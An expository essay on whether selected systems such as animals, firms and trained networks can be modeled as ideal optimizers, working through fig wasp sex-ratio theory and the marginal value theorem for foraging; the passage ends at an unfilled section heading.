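# Do idealized agent models describe products of optimization? Evidence from biology and economics

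## What it means to model a selected system as an agent

Biologists often predict what an animal will do by calculating what would serve it best, and economists do much the same for firms, traders and shoppers. They list the options open to the system, pick a quantity that it supposedly maximizes, work out the best option and compare it with what the system does. An idealized agent model of this kind treats a system as choosing the available option that best serves a fixed goal, given its information and constraints. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls the biological version "agential thinking".

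The usual justification is selection, meaning any process that keeps or strengthens variants that score well and drops or weakens the rest. Natural selection does this to wasps, because wasps that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits. Competition does it to firms, at least where those that lose money close. Training does it to a neural network by adjusting the network's numerical settings in many small steps toward a better score. The question is whether a history of selection justifies predicting the behavior of wasps, firms and neural networks by treating them as ideal agents.

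### The ideal agent and the parts of a model

The formal core comes from decision theory. An ideal agent has a set of options, some information about where each option may lead, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how good it is by the agent's goal. The information takes the form of probabilities. The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

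EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes expected utility theory as the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Philosophers mostly treat this rule as a standard for how people ought to decide, and some reject it even as that. A companion entry on the theory's rivals (2022) covers four challenges, including risk aversion and goods that nobody can weigh against each other. Classical economists have often used the same mathematics to describe how people do decide, and only this descriptive use matters for wasps and firms.

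Suppose a small bird has time to visit one bush before dark. The near bush has 6 berries for certain. The far bush has 12 berries with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. If utility is the number of berries eaten, the near bush has an expected utility of 6 and the far bush 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the ideal bird flies to the far one. Now suppose the bird dies overnight unless it eats at least 5 berries, and utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying. The near bush then has an expected utility of 1 and the far bush 0.6, so the ideal bird chooses the near one, even though the bushes and the probabilities are the same.

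In a 1978 review of optimization theory in evolution, the biologist John Maynard Smith set out four things such a model has to specify. The first is a set of possible strategies, which for the bird are the two bushes. The second is a currency, the measurable quantity that the model assumes is maximized, here berries eaten in one version and the chance of surviving the night in the other. The third is the constraints on the system's options or information, such as the failing light and the bird's inability to see from a distance whether the far bush is full. The fourth is an assumption about heredity, usually that offspring behave roughly as their parents did. Economists seldom state a counterpart to this last assumption, though an argument from competition needs one.

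### The argument from selection

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from selection to agency goes roughly like this:

1. Variants differ in what they do, and their offspring or copies resemble them.
2. Variants that score better spread at the expense of the others.
3. The process runs long enough for the best available variant to arise and take over.
4. Conditions stay as they were while the process ran.
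5. Therefore the survivors act as if they maximized the score.

Each premise is an empirical claim that can fail. Richard Lewontin, a geneticist and prominent critic of this style of explanation, argued in Scientific American's *Adaptation* (1978) that natural selection does not inevitably lead to adaptation. The standard counterexample is the inheritance of the sickle-cell gene, which Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, uses against several versions of the claim that selection maximizes fitness (roughly, success in leaving offspring). One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anemia. Suppose fitness is 1 for people with one copy, 0.9 for people with none and 0.2 for people with two. Selection then settles where the sickle-cell version makes up one ninth of the gene copies in the population, because at that point the two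 versions do equally well on average. This equilibrium is stable, yet only about 20 percent of newborns have the best available phenotype (set of bodily traits). About 79 percent lack the protection, and just over 1 percent have the disease. Parents who each carry one copy cannot reliably pass on their advantage, since on average a quarter of their children get two copies and another quarter get none.

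Given enough time, a mutation might arise that protects against malaria without causing anemia. Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where every individual does the best it can. Birch accepts this picture only if the trait has evolved in one environment for long enough, and its genetics have been malleable enough, for selection to overcome the obstacles. This puts premises 3 and 4 in some tension, because the more time a population needs, the less likely its environment is to stay the same.

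Premise 4 runs into a further difficulty when the conditions include other members of the population. Trees in a forest compete for light. A tree slightly taller than its neighbors gets more light, whatever their height, so selection drives all of them to put resources into tall trunks, although the same forest at half the height would catch just as much sun. Selection can produce an evolutionarily stable strategy here, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Each tree's height is then the best reply to the others, and in that sense each tree is a good maximizer. But as Birch notes, the population's average fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium and is sometimes at its minimum. In other contests, structured like rock-paper-scissors, each type displaces the last and the population never settles. Theorists such as Metz (2008) have found that selection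 maximizes a fixed quantity only when the feedback between a population and its environment is of a particularly simple kind.

Systems differ in which of the four premises they satisfy. Bacteria in a flask come close to satisfying all four, since the experimenter holds conditions constant and the generations are short. Laboratory animals fit premise 4 less well because their ancestors never encountered a feeding machine, and so do trained networks when people use them on tasks unlike the training tasks. Ant colonies fit premise 2 less well. A variant can spread inside a colony while harming it, so whether it "scores better" depends on whether the variant or the colony is being scored. Firms fit premise 1 less well, because a profitable firm does not reproduce and rivals who try to copy it may copy the wrong thing. The market selection hypothesis, the claim that competition removes firms or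 traders that do not maximize and leaves those that do, therefore needs some substitute for inheritance. A large retailer with comfortable margins also fits premise 3 less well, since nothing forces it out quickly when it prices badly.

Birch thinks the approach is still worth pursuing, and his reason seems good. Biologists have found traits that come close to the best available option. Sceptics argue that nobody should expect maximization, because fitness reaches a maximum only under special conditions that natural populations seldom meet. But where biologists have found such traits, those conditions presumably held in the lineage's past, and researchers can investigate what they were. On this view, maximization is a conditional result that researchers establish trait by trait rather than from pure theory.

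### Behaving as if, and working it out

Even where all the premises hold, the conclusion is only that the system behaves as if it maximized something, whether or not it calculates anything. Economists' favorite illustration of such an as-if claim comes from Friedman (1953), *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, which describes an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the mathematical formulas.

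Two as-if claims can share the same mathematics but rest on different causes. Sterelny illustrates this in *From fitness to utility* by comparing models from economics with models from behavioral ecology, the branch of biology that studies behavior as an adaptation. Salmon swim upriver, breed once and die. The journey is dangerous for a large, visible fish in a small, clear stream, so a fish that saved resources for a second attempt would seldom live to use them. Ancient salmon that spent everything on the first attempt left more descendants. An optimality model captures this well, but no salmon ever weighed the odds, and Sterelny credits the "intelligence" of the lineage instead. He suspects that salmon in safe streams would still breed once and die.

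His contrasting case is turtle hunting among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait. On one account, the hunt is a costly signal that brings status and esteem more than calories. This may be the same model that biologists apply to the Arabian babbler, a bird that also uses costly signals. But the hunters use store-bought equipment and the custom may be quite recent, so a long filtering of rival strategies can't explain why the model fits their behavior. It fits because individual hunters learn. If the rewards of turtle hunting disappeared, one would expect the hunters to notice, and the model would still predict their behavior under the new conditions, which it would not do for salmon.

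Most selected behavior probably lies nearer the salmon end and follows a rule of thumb, a simple decision rule that does well in the conditions where it was selected but may do badly elsewhere. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer) points out that several rules may perform about equally well in the environment where they evolved but differently in a new one such as the laboratory, where some do very badly. Observing an animal in its usual environment therefore cannot show which rule it uses. Behavioral ecologists mostly accept this risk. *The unrealistic assumptions of biology* (Collins 2014) quotes a chapter from a book by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which uses the term "modeler's gambit" for the bet that evolved rules mimic the optimum closely enough for researchers to leave the mechanism unexamined. The chapter adds that researchers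 calculate the optimum for a deliberately simplified environment, and that a solution to the simplified problem may not be a good solution to the real one.

### Three tests, and whose behavior they test

An outcome test checks whether behavior matches the optimum calculated for a stated currency and constraints. A consistency test checks whether a set of choices could come from any single ranking or utility function, so the researcher need not specify the system's goal. The simplest requirement is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A stricter one is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the condition that choices under budgets must meet to fit some utility function. Unlike choices under budgets, a plain choice between two items involves no amounts, so it cannot show whether the chooser prefers more of a good to less. *The nematode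 worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that this worm, which is about a millimeter long, passed a test of GARP. A mechanism test checks whether the system internally represents a goal and works out how to reach it.

A system can pass the outcome test but fail the consistency test. For example, a forager might eat to maximize its total energy and meet three foods, always two at a time. An item it leaves uneaten soon disappears.

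| Food | Energy | Minutes needed to eat it | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Offered A and B, the forager should start with B, because it can finish B in 2 minutes and still find A there, for a total of 14. Starting with A yields only 10. Offered B and C, it should take C, because whichever it leaves will vanish and C is worth more. Offered C and A, it should take A for the same reason. So it picks B over A, C over B and A over C. All three choices are optimal, but they appear to violate transitivity if an observer records only the first item taken.

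McNamara, Trimmer and Houston obtained this kind of result in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, using a more general model in which foods appear and vanish with certain probabilities. For some parameter values, the best policy makes similarly circular choices, as Nature News reported in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). In that report, the economist Herbert Gintis praised the paper but denied that the result was anomalous. He argued that the choices only appear to break the rule because there are really more than three options. He is plainly right about the example above. The forager is choosing among "B and then A", "A alone", "C alone" and "B alone", worth 14, 10, 8 and 4, and ranks them consistently. But a failed consistency test means little unless the experimenter knows the right way to describe the options, which they learn by studying the animal's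 natural circumstances.

Consistent choices can also be maladaptive. An animal that always took the smaller of two meals would be perfectly consistent but would starve. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, who concluded that the consistency axioms of economics are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior.

The mechanism test is also independent of the outcome test. Salmon pass an outcome test on how often to breed but would, on Sterelny's account, fail a mechanism test. A driver who plans the fastest route from an outdated map and ends up at a closed bridge passes a mechanism test, because the driver represents a goal and reasons toward it, but does worse than a commuter who takes the same road every day out of habit.

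All three tests depend on the researcher picking the right unit. A worker ant that never reproduces does not fit a model in which it maximizes its own offspring, but it may be a well-designed part of a colony that maximizes the colony's offspring. Similarly, a sales manager who is paid a share of the firm's revenue might cut prices below cost to sell more. Profit maximization then describes the firm poorly, but income maximization describes the manager fairly well. For a trained network, the candidates include the network itself and the larger software system that calls it. If the researcher chooses the unit only after seeing which one fits, the fit is weak evidence for the model.

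### Predicting a direction and predicting a number

Idealized agent models yield predictions of two strengths, and a merchant ship shows the difference. Fuel burned per mile rises roughly with the square of the speed *v*, while wages and hire charges per mile fall as the ship goes faster, so that

cost per mile = *av*² + *b*/*v*

The cost is lowest at *v*\* = (*b*/2*a*)^(1/3). If the price of fuel doubles, *a* doubles, and the best speed falls by about 21 percent. The model therefore predicts both the direction and the size of the change in the ship's speed.

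Predictions about the direction of a change come true fairly easily, because many decision rules produce the same direction. A captain who follows the rule "ease off when the fuel bill goes up" will also slow down, even if the ship's speed is nowhere near the optimum. According to the chapter that Collins quotes, behavioral ecologists are usually satisfied if they predict "merely the rough qualitative form" of a behavior. Correctly predicting that a ship will slow down supports the claim that fuel costs matter to the captain, but it is weak evidence that the captain, or the shipping company, maximizes anything.

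A numerical prediction is harder to match by accident, but selection may not bring behavior all the way to the predicted number. In the ship's case, sailing 10 percent faster or slower than the best speed raises the cost per mile by only about 1 percent, and sailing 20 percent too fast raises it by under 4 percent. This is a flat optimum, meaning that sizeable deviations lose little, so selection against them is weak. Smooth peaks generally have this shape because the loss near the top grows with the square of the deviation. A company whose ships all sail 10 percent too fast may survive indefinitely. When behavior differs from the calculated number, the researcher should therefore also work out how large a loss the deviation causes. A 10 percent deviation that causes a 1 percent loss is about what a selection process of modest strength would produce, but the same deviation with a 30 percent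 loss would count seriously against the model.

Neither sort of prediction is evidence for the model if the modeler can change the currency after each failure. In the example of the bird and its two bushes, an observer who takes berries as the currency predicts that the bird will fly to the far bush, but it flies to the near one. The observer then decides that the bird must be maximizing its chance of surviving the night, and now the model fits. If the bird had flown to the far bush, the observer would have kept the original currency and reported a success. Since no flight could have counted against the claim that the bird maximizes something, the actual flight doesn't support it. Sterelny makes the same complaint about models of human choice, which he considers empirically empty if the modeler may write anything into the agent's values. A modeler can reproduce the preference for sons in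 parts of East Asia by giving parents a utility function that ranks boys above girls, but this assumes the preference that the model was supposed to explain.

Maynard Smith's defense was that tests of an optimality model examine its particular hypotheses about constraints, currency and heredity, not whether nature optimizes. A failed test shows that one of those hypotheses was wrong. This is fair, but it means that a long run of repaired models cannot be cited as evidence that the animals are optimal. Revising a model is reasonable when the new version makes a new prediction that could fail. For example, if the bird is maximizing its chance of surviving the night, then on a colder evening, when it needs 8 berries instead of 5, the 6 certain berries in the near bush will not be enough, and it should fly to the far one.

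## Sex ratios in fig wasps

Biologists often cite the sex ratios of fig wasps as a major success of optimality modeling, though Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, consider the claims of a close fit exaggerated. The theory predicts the fraction of her eggs that a mother should lay as sons, which researchers can check by counting the males and females in a fig. It also leaves modelers little room to change afterwards what they assume the mother maximizes.

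A female wasp carrying pollen squeezes into a fig through an opening so tight that she often loses her wings. Tiny flowers line the inside. She lays eggs in as many flowers as she can, one per flower, and in many species she dies there. A fig may hold the offspring of one mother or a few. Each larva grows in its own gall, a swollen flower. The males emerge first, chew holes in the females' galls and mate with the females inside, often their own sisters. The males also cut an exit tunnel through the wall of the fig. The mated females then fly to other figs, but in most species the males mate only in the fig where they grew up.

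Brothers therefore compete for the same few mates. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1967 and called this local mate competition. If a mother is alone in a fig, an extra son mostly takes matings from his brothers, whereas an extra daughter carries the mother's genes to another fig. The mother does best with just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. If other mothers share the fig, her sons can also mate with their daughters, so sons are worth more to her.

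### Hamilton's formula

Suppose *n* mothers lay equally many eggs in a fig. All but one of them lay a fraction *r* of sons, and the remaining mother lays a fraction *x*. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons win. Measured in units of one clutch (one mother's eggs), it is

W(*x*) = (1 − *x*) + *x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*) × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)]

The first term is the number of her daughters. The fraction after it is her share of all the sons in the fig, and the expression in square brackets is the number of females the sons can mate with.

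At the evolutionarily stable value of *r*, no other *x* does better. A small change in *x* then neither raises nor lowers W, so the slope of W at *x* = *r* is zero:

−1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)/(*nr*) − 1/*n* = 0

An extra son costs the mother a daughter (the −1) and gives her a larger share of the matings (the middle term). He also leaves one female fewer in the fig, and 1/*n* of that loss falls on her own sons. Multiplying by *nr* gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*) = (*n* + 1)*r*, and therefore

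*r*\* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

When two mothers share a fig, a quarter of each mother's offspring should be sons. The fraction rises to a third with three mothers and 45 percent with ten, and it approaches one half as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with her daughters.

An example with two mothers who lay 100 eggs each shows why the result is stable. If half of each mother's eggs are sons, each scores 100, counting 50 daughters plus 50 matings by her sons. A mother who switches to 25 sons has 75 daughters, and her sons win a third of the 125 matings, so she scores about 117 and her strategy spreads. Once both mothers lay 25 sons, each scores 150, and a mother who alone switches to 20 or 30 sons scores about 149. Both would score 180 if both laid 10 sons, but then a mother who switched to 25 would score 193. As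 with the trees that compete for light, selection produces the best response to what the neighbors do and leaves everyone worse off than they could be.

Wasps need a correction, because they have an unusual way of determining sex, which also affects the sex ratios of ant colonies. A fertilized egg becomes a daughter and an unfertilized egg a son. A daughter whose parents are related gets some of her mother's genes through her father as well, while a son has no father. Inbreeding therefore makes daughters more closely related to their mother and leaves sons as they were. The inbreeding coefficient *F* is 0 when mates are no more closely related than random pairs and rises toward 1 with closer inbreeding. In wasps, a daughter counts (1 + 3*F*)/(1 + *F*) times as much as a mating won by a son. If the first term of W carries that weight, the same calculation gives

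*r*\* = (*n* − 1)/*n* × 1/2 × (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*)

For two mothers and *F* = 0.2, this is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1.2/1.4 = 3/14, or about 21 percent sons instead of 25.

### Counting the sons

The theory predicts the fraction of sons and two ways it should vary. It should rise with the number of mothers in the fig, and for the same number of mothers it should be lower in more inbred species. In *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II. On applying the theory*, Frank (1985) put known numbers of wasps into figs and found strong support for both trends, but the fraction of sons was consistently lower than the models predicted. Frank then replaced several unrealistic assumptions, which brought the predictions much closer to the data. Because he made these changes after seeing the data, he did not claim a close match.

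Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, also reported qualitative agreement across thirteen species for broods with one or two mothers. Wasps came closer to the predicted ratio in the situations they met most often, as expected if selection had produced the fit. Later genetic work complicated this evidence by showing that some of the wasps Herre had treated as one species were two. When two mothers in a fig belong to different species, their sons do not compete with each other for mates, so the formula for two mothers does not apply.

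Greeff and Kjellberg compiled 36 data sets on 25 species. The fraction of sons fell in only 2 of 33 data sets when a second mother was present, and in only 1 of 25 when a third was added. The theory therefore predicts the direction of change very well. However, 16 of 24 species had a smaller fraction of sons than predicted in figs with two mothers, as did 17 of 20 in figs with three. The average shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three. These errors are not large, but most are in the same direction, which suggests that the model leaves something out.

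Greeff and Kjellberg discuss eleven possible reasons for the shortfall and dismiss only four as unlikely. For example, researchers may count mothers that laid no eggs. They also usually count adults, while the theory concerns eggs, so their counts may be skewed if more male than female larvae die. In one species, 23 percent of male larvae die, compared with less than 7 percent of females, but in another, the females seem to be more vulnerable. Any of these explanations may be correct for some species, but with so many available, a modeler can nearly always find one that accounts for the shortfall, so each needs its own test.

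Lone mothers are harder to use as a test because no current model gives a usable figure for "just enough" sons. Their broods average 12 percent sons across 39 species. Besides mating, sons open the fig. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a single male succeeds 63 percent of the time and four males 89 percent. Even so, the largest clutches have only about one son for every 24 daughters, so 12 percent looks like more than the minimum. A mother may produce extra sons in case a second mother arrives later.

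### What each mother does

Most of these studies compared the formula with averages. The biologist Steven Orzack objected that the theory is about individual mothers, and that an average can match its prediction even when the mothers do not. Suppose two mothers lay 70 eggs each in a fig where the stable fraction of sons is 3/14. Each should have 15 sons. If a researcher finds 30 sons in the fig, the mothers may have laid 15 each, or one may have laid 5 and the other 25. The average is 15 in both cases, but in the second neither mother did what the model predicts.

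Orzack's objection also bears on whether selection is complete, because if mothers differ due to their genes, no single best variant has taken over. Nobody has tested this in fig wasps. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* (Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues, 2020) compared lone mothers from 25 inbred laboratory lines of this parasitic wasp, which has the same kind of mate competition as fig wasps. Genetic differences between the lines accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in sex ratio.

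In *Testing models of facultative sex ratio adjustment in the pollinating fig wasp*, Greeff and Newman (2010) put two females of *Platyscapa awekei* into each fig and used DNA from 2,489 offspring in 28 figs to work out which mother had laid each egg. They compared two optimality models that differ in what a mother knows. In the first, she responds to the size of both clutches, and the two mothers should lay equal numbers of sons. With clutches of 60 and 30 eggs and this species' *F* of 0.36, each should lay about nine, which is 15 percent of the larger clutch and 30 percent of the smaller. In the second, a mother knows only the size of her own clutch and produces the sex ratio that is best against a typical neighbor.

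The data were 36 times as likely under the first model as under the second. This is good evidence about what information mothers respond to, but it only compares two optimality models, and the better one could still be wrong. Mothers laid an average of 1.3 fewer sons than the first model predicted.

Greeff and Newman also calculated how much fitness mothers lost through these errors. Given what her neighbor had done, the median mother lost 1 percent of the fitness she could have had, a selection coefficient of 0.01. The mean loss was 2.1 percent, because a few mothers laid far too many sons. Simulated mothers who aimed for exactly the right fraction of sons, but whose eggs each became male or female by chance, lost 1.2 percent on average. More than half of the mean loss could therefore come from this imprecision alone. The calculation uses the model's fitness equation, so it would not include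 any loss that the equation leaves out.

The same simulations undermine a test that Orzack had proposed, under which a model passes if observed and predicted sex ratios have a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was only 0.40 for the real wasps, but it averaged 0.39 for the simulated mothers, so even wasps that followed the model would fail the test. Measuring the loss of fitness is better here because the optimum is fairly flat.

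### How much fine adjustment is worth

Greeff and Kjellberg argue that most of the advantage comes from having any female bias at all. They started with a population in which every mother lays half sons and *F* is 0.2. A lone mother who lays 10 percent sons in that population raises her fitness by 80 percent. A mother who always lays 3/14 sons, however many mothers share the fig, still gains 57 percent when she is alone. When two mothers share the fig, she gains 23 percent, and 3/14 is the value the formula gives for that case.

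Adjusting the fraction of sons to the number of mothers in a fig still raises fitness once most mothers lay few sons. A lone mother who lays 10 percent sons instead of 3/14 raises her fitness by about 15 percent. Adjusting to differences between larger groups matters much less. If three mothers share a fig and two of them lay the stable fraction of 2/7, a third who lays 3/14 loses only about 1 percent. Figs with many mothers are also uncommon in most species, so selection rarely acts on what mothers do there. Mothers who lay few sons when alone and somewhat more when sharing a fig would get nearly all of the benefit without matching the formula at every number of mothers.

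### Sons first

A simple laying order can produce this pattern. Fig wasp mothers lay mostly sons at first and then mostly daughters. In a crowded fig, each mother lays fewer eggs, and the eggs she doesn't lay would mostly have been daughters. The fraction of sons therefore rises even if she never detects the other mothers.

Suppose every mother lays 15 sons and then only daughters, and a fig has room for 150 eggs. The last column gives the stable fraction for *F* = 0.2.

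| Mothers | Eggs each | Sons under the rule | Stable fraction of sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 10% | just enough |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 21% |
| 3 | 50 | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 30 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 15 | 100% | 39% |

With up to three mothers in a fig, the rule of thumb gives almost the same sex ratios as Hamilton's formula. A researcher who tested only outcomes in ordinary figs would conclude that these wasps adjust precisely to the number of competitors, but they are actually running out of room to lay eggs. With five or ten mothers, the rule and the formula give different sex ratios.

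In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism in five species in southern China. They let one mother into each fig, killed some of the mothers with ether after one, two, four, six or eight hours, and left others alone. Sons made up 66 to 70 percent of the offspring of mothers killed after an hour, compared with 14 to 21 percent for undisturbed mothers. They also compared figs that seven or nine mothers entered together with figs that the same number entered over a longer period. Spreading out the entries reduced interference and produced more offspring in all four species with reported results, and it significantly lowered the fraction of sons in three.

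Finally, they put as many as 70 mothers at once into figs of one species. The fraction of sons reached 70 percent, although Hamilton's formula predicts no more than 50 percent for any number of mothers. Mothers produce about the same fraction of sons in their first hour of laying, as one would expect if crowding made them stop early.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show convincingly that crowding has this effect, but their conclusion that these wasps do not adjust their sex ratios to the amount of competition goes too far. If crowding were the only cause, a mother would never lay more sons with other mothers present than she lays alone. Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which she does, including three of the five that Wang and colleagues studied. In two species, a mother laid more sons even when the second female could not produce offspring because experimenters had cut off her egg-laying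 organ or irradiated her. *Adaptive and maladaptive sex ratios in a pollinating fig wasp* reports both effects in *Ceratosolen galili*. Its females respond actively to a second mother even when there is plenty of room, and crowding adds to the response when there are three mothers. Many fig wasps therefore seem to combine the sons-first rule with a modest response to other mothers.

### Where the rule goes wrong

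Researchers can distinguish a rule of thumb from a more flexible response only where the two lead to different behavior, as when a lone mother lays few eggs. She has no competitors, so the formula gives her no reason to lay a larger fraction of sons, but the sons-first rule produces one automatically. In 13 of 14 species with data, smaller clutches contain a larger fraction of sons. Part of this pattern may be useful, since a small clutch often means that another mother is present, but the pattern also appears among lone mothers.

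A sharper test is to have a mother share a fig with a female of another species. The other female takes up room, but her sons do not compete to mate with the mother's daughters, so the mother should still lay just enough sons to mate with her daughters. *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes* (Greeff, Mnguni and Warren, 2025) reports this test on *Ceratosolen arabicus*, which pollinates the sycamore fig. The researchers put a female of one of two other species into the fig about half an hour before the *C. arabicus* mother, and compared 20 broods in all. Mothers laid 10 percent sons when alone, 16 percent with a distantly related wasp in the fig, and 25 percent with *C. galili*, a closer relative.

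Crowding explains part of the change, because mothers in shared figs had fewer daughters. But with *C. galili* present they also laid more sons, as if the intruder were a competitor of their own species. Greeff and colleagues estimate that the wrong sex ratio reduced mothers' fitness by 5 percent with the distant relative and 12 percent with *C. galili*, in addition to larger losses from crowding. The experiment was small, but the effect of *C. galili* was large and had strong statistical support.

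Defenders of the theory have a good reply to some of these failures. Selection can shape behavior only in conditions that the animals' ancestors met, so behavior in a fig with 70 mothers is weak evidence of what selection has achieved. Greeff and Kjellberg accept this, despite their criticism. The biologists Stuart West and Allen Herre expected in 2002 that future work would mostly be "dotting i's and crossing t's".

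The reply does not cover *C. arabicus*. About 15 percent of its figs in South Africa's Kruger National Park also contain *C. galili*, and the two species have shared this fig for at least 750 generations. The error lowers fitness by 12 percent and populations number in the millions, so selection has had the time and strength to correct it. Greeff and colleagues suggest that the error persists because the mechanism is too crude. Mothers apparently cannot tell the two species apart, perhaps because they lose much of their antennae entering the fig, so any change that reduced the error would also weaken the useful response to their own species.

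A more promising defense is that selection has shaped the rule itself. Mothers lay sons first in three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago, and many related wasps seem to lay in the opposite order. A model would then optimize the number of sons a mother lays before switching to daughters, based on what does best on average across the figs her species encounters. Models built this way have described the sex ratios of lone mothers well in six species.

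## How animals choose food and when they leave a patch

Models of foraging usually measure an animal's success by the energy it gains per minute, and they assume that animals that feed faster leave more offspring. They use a substitute for offspring because nobody can work out how many a bird gains from one afternoon's search for insects. Researchers modeling fig wasps don't have this problem, since they can count a mother's offspring almost directly. Biologists have tested foraging models on species from diving beetles to ibex. Most of the tests concern when animals leave a patch where food is running out and which foods they ignore.

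### The marginal value theorem

A hummingbird at a fresh flower gets nectar quickly at first and then more slowly as the flower empties. If it leaves each flower too soon, it spends most of its time flying, and if it stays too long, it wastes time on the little nectar that remains. The ecologist Eric Charnov published the solution to this problem in 1976 as the marginal value theorem.

Let *g*(*t*) be the food an animal has obtained after *t* minutes in a patch, and *T* the time it takes to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, its long-term rate of gain is

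R(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*)

At the best stay, *t*\*, a slightly longer or shorter stay makes no difference to R, so the slope of R is zero. This gives

*g*′(*t*\*) = *g*(*t*\*) / (*T* + *t*\*)

The left side is the animal's rate of gain at the moment it leaves, and the right side is its average rate, including travel time. The animal should therefore leave when its current rate falls to the best average rate the habitat allows. Until then, another minute in the patch yields more than an average minute, and afterwards it yields less. The same threshold applies to all patches, even if they differ in quality, and the animal should skip any patch where its rate of gain would never exceed that threshold.

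Suppose an animal obtains a fraction *t*/(*t* + *b*) of a patch's food in *t* minutes, so that *b* is the time it needs to get half. Setting the slope of R to zero gives (*t* + *b*)(*t* + *T*) = *t*(2*t* + *b* + *T*), which simplifies to *t*² = *bT*. The best stay is

*t*\* = √(*bT*)

With *b* = 10 and *T* = 40, the animal should stay 20 minutes and take two thirds of the food. When it leaves, it is gaining 1/90 of the patch's food per minute, which equals its average rate over the 60-minute cycle of travel and feeding. If the journey took 90 minutes, the best stay would be 30 minutes.

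Doubling the food in every patch would not change the best stay in this example, since both sides of the equation would double. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, show that when patches improve, the best stay may lengthen, shorten or remain the same, depending on how the improvement alters the gain curve. The general result is that improving one type of patch shortens the best stay in all the others. Biologists often mistakenly infer that animals should leave sooner when patches are richer on average, as Pyke (2019) does in *Optimal Foraging Theory*. Some experiments have therefore tested predictions that don't follow from the theorem.

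### What a mistimed departure costs

In the example, an animal that stays 30 minutes instead of 20 gains 30/(40 × 70) of a patch per minute, only 3.6 percent less than the maximum. An animal that stays 22 minutes gains 0.2 percent less than the maximum. Because the optimum is flat, selection can easily remove animals that stay for two hours but has little effect on those that stay a few minutes too long.

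The curve is also lopsided. An animal that leaves 10 minutes early loses 10 percent, nearly three times as much as one that leaves 10 minutes late. An animal that cannot time its stays precisely should therefore aim to leave late. If it always misses its target by 10 minutes, early and late equally often, its best target is about 25 minutes. It would then overstay by a quarter on average while doing as well as its poor timing allows.

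The theorem also gives no rule that an animal could follow. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) describes three candidates for an animal that searches at random. Which of the three is best depends on how prey are distributed. If every patch holds the same number of prey, the animal should leave after catching a fixed number. If prey are scattered at random, it should leave after a fixed time. If some patches hold far more prey than others, it should leave once it has gone a certain time without a catch.

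Green also calculated how much food a forager would lose by using either of two simpler rules in the last kind of habitat, which has large and small patches. It would lose about 1 percent of its intake if it used the best rule for large patches in small ones too, and about 43 percent if it ignored how many prey it had caught so far. In such a habitat, selection should make animals sensitive to their recent catches long before it makes them sensitive to patch size.

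### Dung flies and great tits

One of the first tests concerned mating rather than feeding. Female dung flies come to fresh droppings to lay their eggs, and males wait for them there. Each female is a patch for the male. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but the returns diminish and he misses other females in the meantime. The biologist Geoff Parker irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilized would not hatch, which let him tell whose sperm had succeeded. As he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* (2021), the last male to mate fertilized more than 80 percent of the eggs a female had yet to lay, and a minute of a male's time was worth 0.23 eggs.

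Parker used these measurements to estimate the best copulation time, and he describes the observed time as "in the general area predicted". *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs 2001) reports that males stopped 14 percent too early. With the gain curve from the worked example, an error of that size would lower the rate of gain by half a percent.

In 1977, the biologist Richard Cowie varied how long great tits took to travel between several equally good patches in an aviary. The birds stayed longer in each patch when travel took longer, as predicted, but they tended to stay longer than the calculated time. Cowie had assumed that traveling used no more energy than searching. After he allowed for the extra energy used in traveling, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the data. Such a correction lengthens the predicted stay. In the worked example,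 if each journey used extra energy equal to a tenth of a patch's food, the best stay would rise from 20 minutes to about 22.5.

Many other experiments have confirmed that animals stay longer in a patch after longer journeys. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, knew of only two exceptions and thought this might be the most general empirical trend to come out of two decades of modeling in behavioral and evolutionary ecology. But like the prediction that a ship will slow down when fuel costs more, this one gives only the direction of the change, and many models share it. John McNamara had argued that any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain implies the trend, whatever its other details. Stephens adds that the trend would also fit looser models in which animals simply value getting more food in less time.

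### Why animals stay too long

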